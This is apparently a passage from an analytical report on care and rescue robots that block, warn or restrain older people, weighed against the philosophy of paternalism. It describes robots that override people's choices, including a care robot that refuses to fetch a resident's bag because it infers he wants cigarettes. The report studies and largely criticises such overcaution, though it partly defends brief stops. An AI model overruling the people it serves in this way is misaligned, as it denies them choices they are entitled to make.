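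Other natural explanations would be false. The robot could not truthfully say that she was about to get hurt, because it predicted only a distance. It also could not say that there was no other way to help her, because it compared only five places to go and did not consider calling out to her. If she asked why it had stood in that particular spot, the true answer would be that the other acceptable spot would have put the robot closer to the danger.

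Some newer systems make the explanation part of the rule. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a healthcare robot whose user asks it to open the curtains. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps them closed and explains why, but if the user is also highly distressed, it opens them. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine rules for a humanoid that would coach patients with diabetes through exercises. If a patient does fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages her. If that does not work, it asks how she is and what she would prefer. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it tells her the session is suspended and alerts a nurse. In tests in simulation and on a real robot, the software that enforces these rules added a negligible delay.

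The patient who hears that her session is suspended can judge the reason for herself, since she knows whether she is in pain. The woman at table A has no such check, because the robot intervened before its prediction could be tested. If it was wrong, she knows only that she never meant to go there. A record of earlier predictions could help her judge. Whenever the robot watches someone without intervening, that person's path shows whether its prediction was correct, so it could also tell her how often it has been wrong.

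## What the robot counts as harm

A robot can follow consistent rules and explain itself truthfully but still stop people for bad reasons, because its rules depend on what its designers count as harm. The Bristol designers counted very little as harm. The e-puck gives a fall the same score whoever the person is and whatever she was doing, and the NAO's safety score depends only on how far she ends up from the danger.

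Vanderelst and Winfield note that the way the robot reduces its simulated results to one value determines which ethical rules it implements. The robot therefore gives no ethical weight to anything they left out of that value.

### A model with one preference

The NAO's model of the person includes only one of her wants, that the robot follow her orders, and this concerns the robot's movements, not her own. To predict her path, the robot has to work out where she is going, but the model doesn't include her wish to get there.

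The scoring has the same gap. In the journal version, the robot's total drops if it ignores her order but not if it stands in her way. Ignoring "Go to location B" therefore lowers its total more than preventing her from crossing the room.

Suppose the woman is going to table A, which is dangerous, to get her heart pills. The robot blocks her, just as it would if she were going there out of boredom. If missing the pills is worse for her than the danger at the table, the robot has harmed her, but it will log a successful rescue.

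The score is incomplete even as a measure of physical safety, because it uses only the person's final position. A person who walks right past the dangerous table on her way to the other one counts as safe. A person who trips over the robot and breaks her wrist two metres from the danger also counts as safe, with a score of almost 1.

These are gaps in one implementation, and the architecture could fill some of them. Vanderelst and Winfield write that a simulator could also predict a person's internal states, including emotions, and they suggest judging actions by those states when time is short. They cite RIBA, a nursing robot that uses a model of the human body to estimate how comfortable a patient is while it lifts her out of bed. Comfort during a lift is easier to estimate than the value of reaching a table, because it depends largely on physical forces that a robot can measure. Sensors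 can't detect why a person wants to reach the table, but the person could tell the robot.

### Risk, and who bears it

Someone who crosses a wet floor without slipping has taken a risk but suffered no harm. The Bristol engines cannot distinguish risk from harm because they simulate each action only once, and in that run the person either reaches the danger or does not.

Including the probability can reverse the robot's decision. In the hole example, Winfield's rule scores a fall at 10 and a collision at 4, so the robot chooses the collision. But if there is only a 5% chance that the woman will walk into the hole, because she will probably notice it, the expected harm of leaving her alone is 0.5 (0.05 × 10), while the harm of the collision is still 4. By this calculation, the robot should get in her way only if her chance of falling is above 40% (4 ÷ 10).

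Shadow, the Extremadura robot, already simulates many walks. It could roughly estimate the risk of a collision from the share that end in one, if it also had the probability of each destination and gaze angle.

The scores also do not record who took the risk. A woman who falls on her own rug is hurt herself, but a man who leaves a pan on a lit hob and goes to lie down could start a fire that kills his neighbours. The version of the e-puck's engine that adds up severities would count more people in the second case, but it would not take into account that the neighbours had no say in the risk.

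The NAO's formula would not account for the fire, because if the hob is the dangerous place, the man's score improves as he moves away from the pan.

Whether a risk that people choose for themselves should count for less is a question about paternalism. Designers cannot address it with a score that combines harm from chosen risks with other harm.

### Costs that arrive after the simulation ends

A fall happens within the short time that these robots simulate (10 seconds for the e-puck), but the effects of walking less take weeks or months to appear.

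Simulating further ahead would not solve the problem, because the engine evaluates each stop as if it were the only one, and a single stop does almost no lasting damage. The damage comes from a hundred stops, or from her deciding after the hundredth that getting up is not worth the trouble.

Lagacé, St‐Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of 14 days of head‐down bed rest and an exercise countermeasure*, measured the effects of complete inactivity. They kept 22 healthy people aged 55 to 65 in bed for two weeks, tilted six degrees head down. The muscles that straighten the knee, which people need for climbing stairs and getting out of a chair, lost 13.4% of their strength. Half of the volunteers also did 60 to 75 minutes of supervised exercise a day, which preserved the volume of their thigh muscles but not their strength. Four weeks after the bed rest, average strength was about 5% below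 its starting level, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Bed rest is a more extreme case than having a robot interrupt some of your walks. But the volunteers were fairly young, fit and well fed, and Lagacé and colleagues cite research in which older people lost more. The study is good evidence that strength can fall quickly, but we can't tell from it how many blocked walks would have a noticeable effect.

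Confidence may suffer as well. *The perceived control model of falling* (2023) proposes that people who expect to be hurt, and feel they can do little to prevent it, are at risk of restricting their activity more than necessary. That can start a cycle of weaker muscles, more falls and isolation. In a cohort of 543 older adults, *Frailty, falls and poor functional mobility predict new onset of activity restriction* (2023) found that 55 (10.1%) began to restrict their activities within a year because of concerns about falling. *Is frailty associated with increased concerns about falling and activity restriction* (Nicklen, Delbaere and Ellmers, 2025) reviewed 12 studies and found that frailer people tend to worry more about falling.

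None of this research involved a robot. A robot that keeps stepping in front of a woman might well convince her that she is not safe on her feet, while one she trusts to catch real dangers might make her more willing to walk, but nobody has measured either effect.

Hospitals that judge their staff mainly by falls are a closer parallel. *Safe Mobility in Hospitalised Older Adults* (2025) warns that strict "zero falls" goals can create a culture of fear and punishment in which nurses keep patients in bed or discourage them from walking. Nurses know from their professional standards that this is bad practice, but a robot that scores outcomes only by falls has no such standard.

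The simulation's short horizon also understates how bad a fall is. A woman who breaks her hip may spend weeks in bed and lose strength, but the simulation ends long before that. A fair comparison would follow both outcomes for months, and would not always favour leaving her alone.

### Evidence from alarms and restraints

Many hospitals already detect dangerous movement with a mobilisation alarm, often a pressure pad on the bed or chair, that sounds or pages a nurse when a patient gets up. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analyses of Mobilization Alarms for Prevention of Falls* (Haines, Stephen and colleagues, 2026) combined the randomised trials. Patients with alarms fell 0.93 times as often as those without (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.04), and the ratio for falls that caused an injury was 1.00 (0.87 to 1.16). If the small difference in falls were real, alarms would prevent about two falls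 a year on a full 30-bed ward.

Non-randomised studies gave more favourable results for alarms, but Haines and colleagues found a reason to distrust them. In studies whose researchers had not registered their plans in advance, falls were unusually rare in the last few measurements taken with the alarms in use. Registered trials showed no such pattern, which suggests that some researchers in the unregistered studies stopped collecting data when the results looked good.

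In an earlier randomised trial on 16 nursing units of an urban hospital, units that promoted alarms used them on 64 of every 1,000 patient-days, and the other units on fewer than 2. Over 18 months, the two groups did not differ significantly in falls, injuries or the number of patients whom staff physically restrained.

*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports another trial, in which 18 wards in Melbourne cut back on alarms or stopped using them, in a random order. Patients normally fell about 10 times per 1,000 bed-days, and the trial tested whether an increase of more than 2 falls could be ruled out. For the wards that cut back, the upper limit of the estimated increase was 2.00, just inside the margin. For the wards that tried to stop altogether, it was 3.68, so an increase above the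 margin remained possible. Patients on those wards said that alarms disturbed their sleep less often.

The same paper cites observational research in which 52% of alarms were false and a nurse who was not already in the room took 65 seconds on average to respond. The failure of alarms shows that detecting a movement prevents harm only if useful help arrives in time. A robot in the room could respond much faster than a nurse outside it, so it would not necessarily fail as the alarms did.

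Belts and bedrails prevent movement, but there is only poor evidence that they prevent injuries. Tinetti and colleagues (1992) followed 397 nursing-home residents in Connecticut who could walk and were not restrained at the start. Over a year, staff restrained 122 of them at least some of the time. Of these, 17% had a serious injury from a fall, compared with 5% of the others, and the link remained after the researchers adjusted for other risk factors.

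Staff tend to restrain the people who are most likely to fall, so the figures do not prove that restraints cause injuries. In a hospital study, *Prevalence, Risk Factors and Outcomes Associated with Physical Restraint* (2023), 22.5% of restrained patients fell, compared with 2.7% of the rest. But only 46 of the 174 restrained patients who fell did so after staff had applied the restraint. Most of the others may have been restrained because they had fallen.

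Experiments that reduce restraint avoid this problem. *Interventions for preventing and reducing the use of physical restraints* (2023), a review by the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 11 studies with 19,003 care-home residents, aged about 85 on average. Homes that adopted a least-restraint policy had 14% fewer residents in restraints of any kind and 46% fewer in belts, with little or no change in falls. The evidence on falls is of low certainty, and a 14% cut in restraint might be too small to have a visible effect on them. The review also lists harms that restraint can cause, including pressure ulcers, incontinence, fear, anger and reduced walking ability. It found no studies from people's own homes.

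These trials found little support for the assumption behind the robot's score, that less movement means less harm. However, a robot that stands in a doorway for ten seconds restricts a person much less than a belt does.

### A rule that charges for the stop

The rule below is this report's own proposal, and none of the robots described so far uses it. The robot should intervene only if

p × S × e > C

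- p is the chance that the person will come to harm if the robot does nothing.
- S is the severity of that harm, including its effects in later months.
- e is the chance that the intervention prevents it.
- C is the cost of thwarting her. It includes whatever she wanted and did not get, any fright or injury from the stop, and its contribution to the slow loss of strength and confidence.

S and C need a common unit, and a convenient one is a brief, unwanted stop. An ordinary block then has C = 1, and a harm as bad as 50 such stops has S = 50. If more than one intervention passes the test, the robot should choose the one with the largest difference between the two sides.

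Two examples are a woman crossing her living room toward a rug with a curled edge and the man who left his pan on the hob. For the woman, p is 1 in 60, the share of alarms that are real in the earlier estimate for a home. Her e for blocking is 0.85, the rate at which Shadow found a remedy. The other numbers are invented to show how the rule works.

| Intervention | p | S | e | p × S × e | C | Passes? |
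|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block her path to the rug | 1/60 | 50 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 1 | No |
| Call out "mind the rug" | 1/60 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Switch off the hob | 1/100 | 20,000 | 0.95 | 190 | 5 | Yes |
| Keep him from leaving the kitchen | 1/100 | 20,000 | 0.5 | 100 | 20 | Yes |

Although a fall is 50 times as bad as a stop, blocking the woman is not worth it because 59 of every 60 blocks would be for nothing. Calling out is less likely to work but barely inconveniences her. If her bones are brittle and a fall would be as bad as 500 stops, blocking becomes the better choice, even though the room and her path are the same. It then scores 7.1 for the harm it prevents, against 1 for the harm of stopping her.

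For the fire, both interventions pass easily, and switching off the hob is better because the man loses only a cold dinner. If a designer ignores harm that people risk to themselves, and three quarters of the fire's severity falls on the neighbours, switching off the hob still scores about 143. Under the same policy, the severity of the woman's harm drops to zero, and the robot may not even call out.

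C should vary. At its false-alarm rate, Shadow would head toward an obstacle about 12 times a day in the home imagined earlier, and the twelfth interruption of a day is probably worse for the woman than the first. If C rose with each recent stop, the robot would become more reluctant to interfere again. This would count the long-term burden on her only crudely, but without simulating months of her life.

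The rule simplifies the real choice by treating harm as all or nothing, and it needs a probability that the Bristol simulators do not produce. It also does exact arithmetic on guesses, although even a guess for C is better than the zero that the existing scores imply.

### Who sets the weights

Engineers can estimate p and e from records of what people did when the robot left them alone and when it stepped in, but S and C are judgements about what matters. The constants in the NAO's formula were arbitrary, which is acceptable in a demonstration with two robots, but someone would have to justify the constants for a robot used in a person's home.

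Hospitals sometimes make the same judgement openly. Before the Melbourne trial, Pu and colleagues asked a committee of managers and clinicians how many falls alarms would have to prevent to justify their drawbacks, including staff time and disturbed sleep. The committee decided by majority vote on 2 falls per 1,000 bed-days. Such an explicit threshold for when interruptions are justified is rare. The committee represented the hospitals, and the patients who were losing sleep had no vote.

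People responsible for someone's safety may give little weight to that person's freedom. The title of *We usually choose safety over freedom* (2022), a focus-group study of dementia carers, quotes one of the participants. But the carers' practice was more varied than the title suggests. They described raising bedrails at night at residents' request, and one nursing assistant thought getting agitated patients moving was more important than giving them drugs that make them fall.

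In the rug case, the woman herself is the obvious person to set C. A doctor can tell her how likely a fracture is at her age and how long it would take to heal, but only she knows how much she minds being stopped. Because C is measured in needless stops, she can set it by saying how many she would put up with to avoid one such fall. If she lacks the capacity to decide, someone else has to decide for her.

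The man with the pan cannot set the weights alone, because most of the harm would fall on his neighbours. A landlord, a fire service or a legislature would have a better claim to set the weights for harm to them, and the neighbours would be entitled to know what those weights were.

### A refusal that counts

Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson gave weight to a person's refusal years before the first consequence engine. Their medication robot, described earlier, accepts a refusal when little is at stake. They wrote in Scientific American that its ethical principle also determines how often it reminds the patient. According to AZoRobotics, the robot might insist or report the refusal to a human overseer if the patient cannot do without the medicine.

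In a worked example for an eldercare robot, the Andersons scored each possible action against seven duties. On respect for autonomy, reminding the patient scores 0, warning her scores −1 and notifying someone else scores −2, so the robot needs a stronger reason to warn her than to remind her, and a stronger one still to notify someone else. Another of the seven duties is to prevent the patient's immobility, and no Bristol score includes anything like it.

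The Andersons used a learning program to find the balance between the duties. According to *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, in Philosophy Now, the program extracted the principle from particular cases in which experts in ethics had clear intuitions. The method follows the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed generalising from judgements about cases, testing the resulting principle on new cases and revising it until the principle and the judgements agree. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) used the same approach for a later eldercare robot, with cases on which ethicists agree.

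Deriving the weights from cases on which ethicists agree is more principled than using an engineer's guess, and others can dispute the recorded cases. But the agreed cases are the easy ones. Ethicists may all agree that a patient can skip a painkiller and should not skip insulin, and the program must then extrapolate to everything in between. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, argue that AI researchers must respect the expertise of ethicists. But ethicists have no special knowledge of how much a particular person minds a reminder, so their weights would apply equally to someone who finds it helpful and someone who finds it humiliating.

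The medication robot also has more certain information than a rescue robot, because the patient has said no and has not taken the pill. A rescue robot can only guess where the woman is going, and its threshold should depend on how often it guesses wrong. Rearranged, the corrected rule is that the robot should intervene only if S is greater than C ÷ (p × e). If harm is certain, the intervention always works and C is 1, any harm worse than a single stop justifies a block. With the figures for the rug, the harm has to be as bad as 71 stops. A threshold that suits a patient refusing her pills would therefore be far too low for a woman walking across her living room.

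## When stopping a person is paternalism

Under the rule p × S × e > C, the robot weighs the burden of being stopped against the harm it expects to prevent. Many philosophers would object to using this rule on an adult who knows about a danger and has decided to accept it. In their view the choice is hers, even if the rule favors stopping her, and a robot that stops her for her own good is acting paternalistically.

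Gerald Dworkin, an American philosopher, defines the idea in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, which writers on robots often cite. Someone acts paternalistically toward a person by doing something, or by failing to do it, when three conditions hold:

- The act interferes with her liberty or autonomy.
- She has not consented to it.
- The only reason for it is a belief that it will improve her welfare or promote her interests or values.

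A woman who has not yet noticed the robot has neither agreed nor refused, which is enough to meet the second condition. Under the third condition, switching off the hob for the man who went to lie down is not purely paternalistic, because it also protects his neighbours. A care home that installs a robot to block doorways so that it can save on night staff is not acting paternalistically either. This does not excuse the care home, which restricts its residents without even meaning to help them. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a review, quotes a similar worry that relatives will force a robot on someone who can decide for herself because they want to spend less time on her care.

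Dworkin's conditions identify paternalism without settling whether it is wrong. The best-known position on that question is the soft paternalism of Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, quotes Feinberg's rule that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when a "temporary intervention" is necessary to find out whether it is voluntary. A hard paternalist thinks interference is sometimes right even when the person understands the danger and has freely chosen it. Feinberg was concerned with criminal law, but the distinction applies equally well to a nurse, a relative or a robot.

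### From a warning to a grip

A robot that expects a woman to trip over a ball could warn her, drive up beside the ball so that she notices it, stand in her way, or take hold of her. Suppose she has agreed to none of these and the robot's only purpose is to protect her. All four acts then meet Dworkin's second and third conditions, so whether each one is paternalistic depends on whether it interferes with her liberty or autonomy.

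| Act | Does it interfere? | What a soft paternalist would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Warn her | Usually not | Always, within reason |
| Move beside the ball | Slightly, if she can still go where she likes | Yes, preferably with an explanation |
| Block her way | Yes | Briefly, to find out whether she knows about the ball |
| Hold her | Yes, by force | Briefly, and only if nothing milder would work |

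A warning gives a person information and leaves her free to ignore it, but it can still interfere if it carries a threat. An essay on a University of Oxford blog imagines a home system that advises you to put the wine back in the fridge and go to bed, or else it will notify your family and your physician. The essay asks whether the scene would look different if you were eighty. Warnings can also be a nuisance. *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2012) suggests that if someone with dementia who is well enough to live at home opens a drawer of sharp knives, even a warning could be inappropriate and irritating.

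Moving beside the obstacle is harder to classify. When Shadow, the Extremadura robot, did this, the volunteers with the joystick never saw the ball and went around the robot only because it was in front of them, so it changed their route without telling them anything. That resembles a nudge, which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define as a way of arranging choices that changes behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options". One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is painting lane lines closer together before a sharp bend, so that drivers feel they are going faster and slow down.

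Critics worry that some nudges are manipulative. The 2014 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains manipulation as interference with the way a person decides, whereas coercion interferes with the choice itself. A robot beside a backpack in plain view is not manipulative in this sense, since the walker can see both. If the robot steers her away from a hidden ball, she stays safe but doesn't learn that the ball is there, and may trip over it tomorrow. A robot that said "there's a ball here" as it pulled up would avoid this problem.

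How much a robot interferes with a person by blocking her path depends on the room. In an open space she can walk around a small robot and lose a few seconds, but in a doorway the same robot shuts her in. Sharkey and Sharkey compare a robot that keeps an older person out of certain places to imprisonment at home without trial. They point out that carers can already restrict someone's liberty to protect her, but the law gives them procedures for deciding when, and a robot could bypass those procedures unnoticed.

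None of the robots in the Bristol or Extremadura experiments physically restrained anyone. Sharkey and Sharkey accept that restraint is hard to object to in some cases, such as when an older person is about to walk into heavy traffic, but they worry about how a robot would judge what is dangerous. A robot allowed to gently restrain someone at the kerb might also take away a bottle of alcohol in case its owner gets drunk and falls, and they warn of a slippery slope toward "authoritarian robotics". They also observe that the surest way to keep anyone physically safe is to put them in a straitjacket in a padded room. The NAO's safety formula would give that arrangement a nearly perfect score because it measures only distance from danger.

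### Mill's unsafe bridge

The classic case of a justified stop comes from chapter 5 of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Someone sees a man about to cross a bridge that is known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says that anyone may seize the man and turn him back without any real infringement of his liberty, because "liberty consists in doing what one desires" and the man does not want to fall into the river.

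On its own, this reasoning would justify too much interference. A smoker does not desire lung cancer either, so by the same argument taking away his cigarettes would not infringe his liberty. Mill prevents this by limiting the argument to cases where the harm is certain. Where there is only a danger, he says, only the person himself can judge whether his reason for running the risk is good enough. Others should warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, is delirious, or is too excited or absorbed to think properly.

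So the permission to seize the man rests on four premises, and a consequence engine has something different to offer on each.

| Mill's premise | What the robots' engines have |
|---|---|
| The harm is certain | Usually one simulated run, which ends in harm or does not |
| He does not know about the danger | An assumption (Bristol), or an estimate of what the person can see (Extremadura) |
| He does not want the outcome | A fixed score for how bad the outcome is |
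| There is no time to warn him | The person's speed and distance, which would give the time left |

The first premise fails most clearly. A single simulated run that ends in the hole looks like certainty only because the engine did not try other runs. In the home imagined earlier, about one alarm in 60 would be real. By any reading of Mill, that is "only a danger", and it would entitle the robot only to call out a warning.

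Like the robot, the passer-by at the bridge cannot see into the man's mind, but he can make a good inference about what the man knows. Hardly anyone knowingly steps onto a bridge that is about to collapse, so a man who does so has probably not heard about the danger. The inference is weaker for more ordinary dangers, because plenty of people knowingly walk across a rug with a curled edge. The Bristol simulator's assumption that people don't know about a hazard is therefore reasonable for a pit in the floor but poor for most of the hazards in a living room. Shadow does better because it works out what the walker can see, though not what she remembers.

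The third premise is nearly always true of a fall. It is harder to apply when the harm is uncertain, because it then depends on whether what she is going to fetch is worth the risk, and the engines have no information about that.

The engine could calculate how long the woman has before she reaches the hole, and the result would usually count against blocking her. A warning and a block both depend on her noticing and stopping, but a warning usually reaches her sooner. Saying "hole!" takes about a second. In that second a NAO walking at 0.08 metres per second covers 8 centimetres, and even a robot as fast as an ordinary walker covers 1.4 metres. Unless the robot is already almost beside her, if it has time to get in her way it also has time to speak first, and it can keep moving while it speaks.

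There are exceptions, such as a woman who cannot hear the robot or does not understand its language. In Dworkin's version of the bridge example, the man speaks only Japanese, and a soft paternalist would hold him back until someone could find out whether he knew the bridge was unsafe.

Shadow's volunteers crossed a room while reading a sheet of paper. Read literally, Mill's exception for people too absorbed to think would allow force against them even when the danger is uncertain. But unlike a delirious patient, a distracted reader needs only a word to bring her attention back. Once she has looked up and seen the backpack, the exception no longer applies to her.

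### Stop once, explain, then let her pass

A robot could respond to all this by stopping the woman once, telling her what it expects to happen, and moving aside if she still wants to go. This is close to Feinberg's temporary intervention, and the philosopher C. L. Ten reads Mill in much the same way. In the Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, Ten considers a man who condemns the people who pulled him off the bridge. Ten argues that the man's objection makes any further interference wrong, but not the first, because his rescuers did not know at the time that he would object.

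The proposal also matches what people in elder care say they want. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) found that people brought up safety more often than autonomy, perhaps because autonomy came up mostly when a resident refused a therapy session. When they discussed autonomy, they emphasized residents keeping the final say over their own decisions.

A great deal depends on whether the robot remembers her answer. The NAO's engine starts afresh about once a second, so if the woman walks on after a stop, the engine predicts the same danger and sends the robot to block her again. At 12 alarms a day, a robot that blocked her each time would stop her about 4,400 times a year. If each stop lasted ten seconds, she would lose only about 12 hours a year, but she would also have to explain herself 4,400 times to a robot that never remembered her answer.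 A person who had to do that would probably stop getting up, and the repeated questions, however polite, would then amount to coercion.

In the Bristol trials where the proxy human could answer "ok, understood", the robot reclassified the individual as "responsible". It would be better to record which hazard the answer was about. A woman who knows about a rug may not know that the kitchen floor is wet. Her answer about the rug should hold until the rug, or something about her, changes. Someone with dementia may forget both the hazard and the conversation, so the robot would need a different arrangement, based on tests of her capacity to decide.

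The wording of the warning matters too. Feinberg allows stopping a person temporarily to find out whether she is acting voluntarily and with knowledge. A woman who hears only that a table is dangerous, which is all the information the NAO had about it, is hardly better able to make an informed choice than before, so the stop has not served the purpose that would justify it.

Suppose the woman doesn't reply to the robot, because she is out of breath or thinks it absurd to answer. Mill puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere with an adult of sound mind, but on whoever objects to interfering with a child. The Bristol default treats a proxy human as irresponsible until it replies, which puts an adult in the child's position. If the woman heard the explanation and stepped around the robot, a robot that followed Mill would take that as her answer.

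Stopping her may also hurt her. A person who walks unsteadily may lose her balance if she has to halt or turn quickly to avoid a machine in front of her. The rescue experiments could not measure this risk, because nearly all of them used robots in place of people. If, as in the earlier figures, one alarm in 60 is real and a block prevents the fall 85% of the time, 1,000 blocks prevent about 14 falls. If more than about one block in 71 caused a fall, the robot would therefore cause more falls than it prevented, even if every real danger would otherwise have ended in a fall.

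Blocking her earlier and from farther away would give her room to slow down, but the robot's predictions are worse at that distance, so more of the stops would be needless. Speech avoids most of this trade-off. Feinberg's rule also requires the intervention to be necessary, and a physical stop seldom is if the robot can ask "have you seen the rug?" while she is still three metres away. Physical stops would then be for the rare cases where she does not respond and the danger is close and serious.

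### Whether a machine can be paternalistic

Dworkin's third condition requires a belief about what is good for the person, and the Bristol robots had only a score. The philosopher Michael Kühler discusses the same problem in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps* (2021), which looks at apps that use AI to steer people toward a healthier life. He agrees that such apps have no intentions and no idea of the good, but thinks the definition needs only a slight change to cover them. In his view, an app can be the paternalistic party because it pursues a goal and behaves as if it had a notion of what is good for its user, even though programmers supplied that notion.

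He compares this to parents who tell an older child to look after a younger one. The parents may have made the arrangement, but the older child decides when to interfere and is also being paternalistic. The comparison suits an app that learns its own ways of influencing people. It suits the first consequence engines less well, because their designers fixed in advance what counts as harm and how the robot must rank it, so those robots look more like their designers' instruments.

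Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024), in *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, prefer the phrase "robot-mediated paternalism", which they define as a robot taking part in an action meant to benefit a user who does not know the action's purpose or does not want the benefit. They accept that a robot can carry out a paternalistic act but want people to judge the act together with the design process that produced it.

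Their example is María, who lives alone after a stroke. She has refused a nurse, and her son offers her a robot that would send him alerts about her health. If he imposes it on her, its presence is paternalistic even before it does anything, and each alert she has not agreed to is another instance. Tracing the paternalism to the people responsible for the robot seems the most useful way to look at a robot that blocks people, because those people can change its behaviour. The woman in the doorway can complain to the company that set the threshold or to the son who switched the robot on, and both can give reasons.

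Ho argues in *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* that a robot has less right to interfere than a person would in the same position. In Ho's example, Jane has fallen on the stairs and waves away a stranger, Charlie. Ho thinks Charlie may still help her, because people owe each other goodwill simply as people, and his concern for her counts slightly in favour of helping. A robot has no concern to express, so it lacks that reason. If Jane resents the help, she can be angry with Charlie, and he can apologise. Anger at a robot is pointless, and Ho says she should direct it at the people who designed or deployed the machine.

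Ho claims only that, other things being equal, human interference is easier to justify than a robot's, and in a rescue other things are seldom equal. The comparison with Charlie doesn't apply if nobody else is in the house, but in a care home with a nurse along the corridor, it gives the robot a reason to call the nurse instead of standing in the doorway itself.

Ho holds that an owner who is willing to have her robot interfere is not a victim of paternalism. Kühler replies, in effect, that agreeing to use a system is not agreeing to everything it does, especially things the user could not have known about. He compares the system to a friend you ask for advice who then hides options from you.

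Whether prior consent justifies a robot's intervention depends on what the person agreed to. A woman who tells her robot to block the cellar stairs after dark has consented to that block, but if she only ticked a box for "safety features", she has consented to very little. She also has to be able to change her mind, and ordinary design details can prevent that. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* quotes research on PARO, a robot seal that older people with dementia could not turn off because its switch was hidden between its tail fins.

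### The case for overruling an informed choice

Sarah Conly, an American philosopher, defends hard paternalism in her 2012 book *Against Autonomy*. She starts from psychological research showing that people choose badly when pursuing their own goals. They discount the future, misjudge small probabilities and expect to be luckier than average. Telling them the facts often fails because the same biases affect how they use the information. If a law can reliably get people what they want in the long run, Conly thinks it isn't disrespectful to force them to follow it, and she would ban cigarettes. She requires that the banned activity really conflict with people's own long-term goals, that the ban work, that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and that no other measure achieve the same result more efficiently.

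This position is more modest than the word "hard" suggests. Dworkin calls paternalists "weak" if they interfere only with a person's means and "strong" if they also overrule her ends. (Ten uses the same two words for what Feinberg calls soft and hard.) Conly is a weak paternalist in Dworkin's sense, since she would stop people only from defeating their own purposes. The woman who crosses the curled rug probably wants to stay out of hospital and go on living at home, and she may be wrong about how steady she is.

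There are other arguments for stopping a person. Mill himself opposed letting people sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give up all of it. An older woman who ignores a warning is exercising her independence, but a broken hip can take much of it away, so a brief stop might protect her freedom over the longer run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also argues from agreement that people who know they underrate future benefits might accept a requirement to wear seat belts. People who know they will one day be unsteady might similarly accept a robot that stops them.

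Ten replies that defenders of compulsory seat belts often say going without one gains the driver almost nothing, whereas climbing a mountain is worth its risks. He suspects that they admire mountaineers and see no point in driving unbelted, and so are judging other people's benefits by their own tastes. A thirty-five-year-old designer could easily do the same when setting C for an eighty-five-year-old woman, unable to see why she won't just ask someone to fetch her book.

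Feinberg held that a competent person has something like a nation's sovereignty over voluntary choices about her own life. This sovereignty does not come in degrees or depend on anyone's tastes. *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) explains that, on his view, it makes no difference whether the harm is large or the coercion needed to prevent it is small. If he is right, p × S × e > C is the wrong kind of rule for an informed refusal, because a large enough S would outweigh any refusal.

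A robot could combine the two views by using the rule only until it knows what she wants. While she walks toward the rug in silence, it has to weigh what she might want against the chance that she will fall. Once she has heard the warning and said that she is going anyway, it lets her go. Such a robot will sometimes let a woman fall when it could have caught her, and Conly would say that the woman herself would have preferred to be stopped.

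But Conly's own conditions rule out most of the blocks a home robot might attempt. With the earlier figures, blocking the woman at the rug fails because the ratio of benefits to costs is 0.71 to 1. If her bones are brittle, the ratio rises to 7.1 and the block passes that condition, but it fails on efficiency, because a strip of tape would hold the rug's edge flat without taking away the rug or stopping her walk. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope, who also thinks hard paternalism is sometimes right, requires strong evidence, significant harm, a weak or irrational interest in the choice, and no less restrictive alternative. An engine whose alarms are mostly false cannot supply that evidence, and it has no information about her interest in the choice.

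Pope also lists among the view's defenders the medical ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who defend single acts of hard paternalism but not policies. A doctor who overrules one patient can consider everything she knows about him. A robot's evaluation rule applies to everyone it meets until someone changes the software, so even if the robot blocks a person only once, it is applying a policy. Someone who accepts hard paternalism from a doctor could therefore consistently reject it from a robot.

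Asking a robot's owner in advance would avoid much of the dispute. If people would agree to some stops, as the seat-belt argument assumes, the owner can say which ones, and those stops are then no longer paternalistic.

### Guide dogs and a bag of cigarettes

Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey unsafe commands, such as an order to step forward when a car is coming. Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, propose the same ability for service robots. Their plan, an entry in a robot ethics competition, has five steps. The robot keeps a set of constant objectives, such as the person's safety. It works out what the person wants now, and then how they intend to get it. Next it checks whether the instruction conflicts with the constant objectives. If so, it mediates, which can range from suggesting another way to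 ignoring the instruction.

A guide dog's refusal to lead its handler into the path of a car comes close to satisfying all of Mill's premises. The handler cannot see the car, does not want to be hit and has no time for a discussion, and the harm is nearly certain. The handler also chose to work with a dog that refuses in such cases, so on Ho's view the refusal is not paternalistic. The dog only declines to lead, without blocking or holding the handler, who learns from the refusal that something is there.

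Paster and colleagues apply their method to Mohammed, a care-home resident with respiratory problems and depression. He asks the robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag from another room. The robot offers chewing gum, and when he insists on the bag, it concludes that he wants the cigarettes that may be inside. Bringing them would conflict with the objective of protecting his health, so the robot refuses and suggests gum, meditation or a talk with a nurse.

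Almost every premise fails in this case. Mohammed knows what smoking does and wants to smoke, one cigarette will do him no certain harm, and there is plenty of time to talk. Paster and colleagues admit much of this. Their framework assumes that he shares the robot's goal of protecting his health, when he may prefer smoking if the choice is his. They also note that the bag might contain a phone, in which case the robot would have refused him his phone because it wrongly inferred his reasons.

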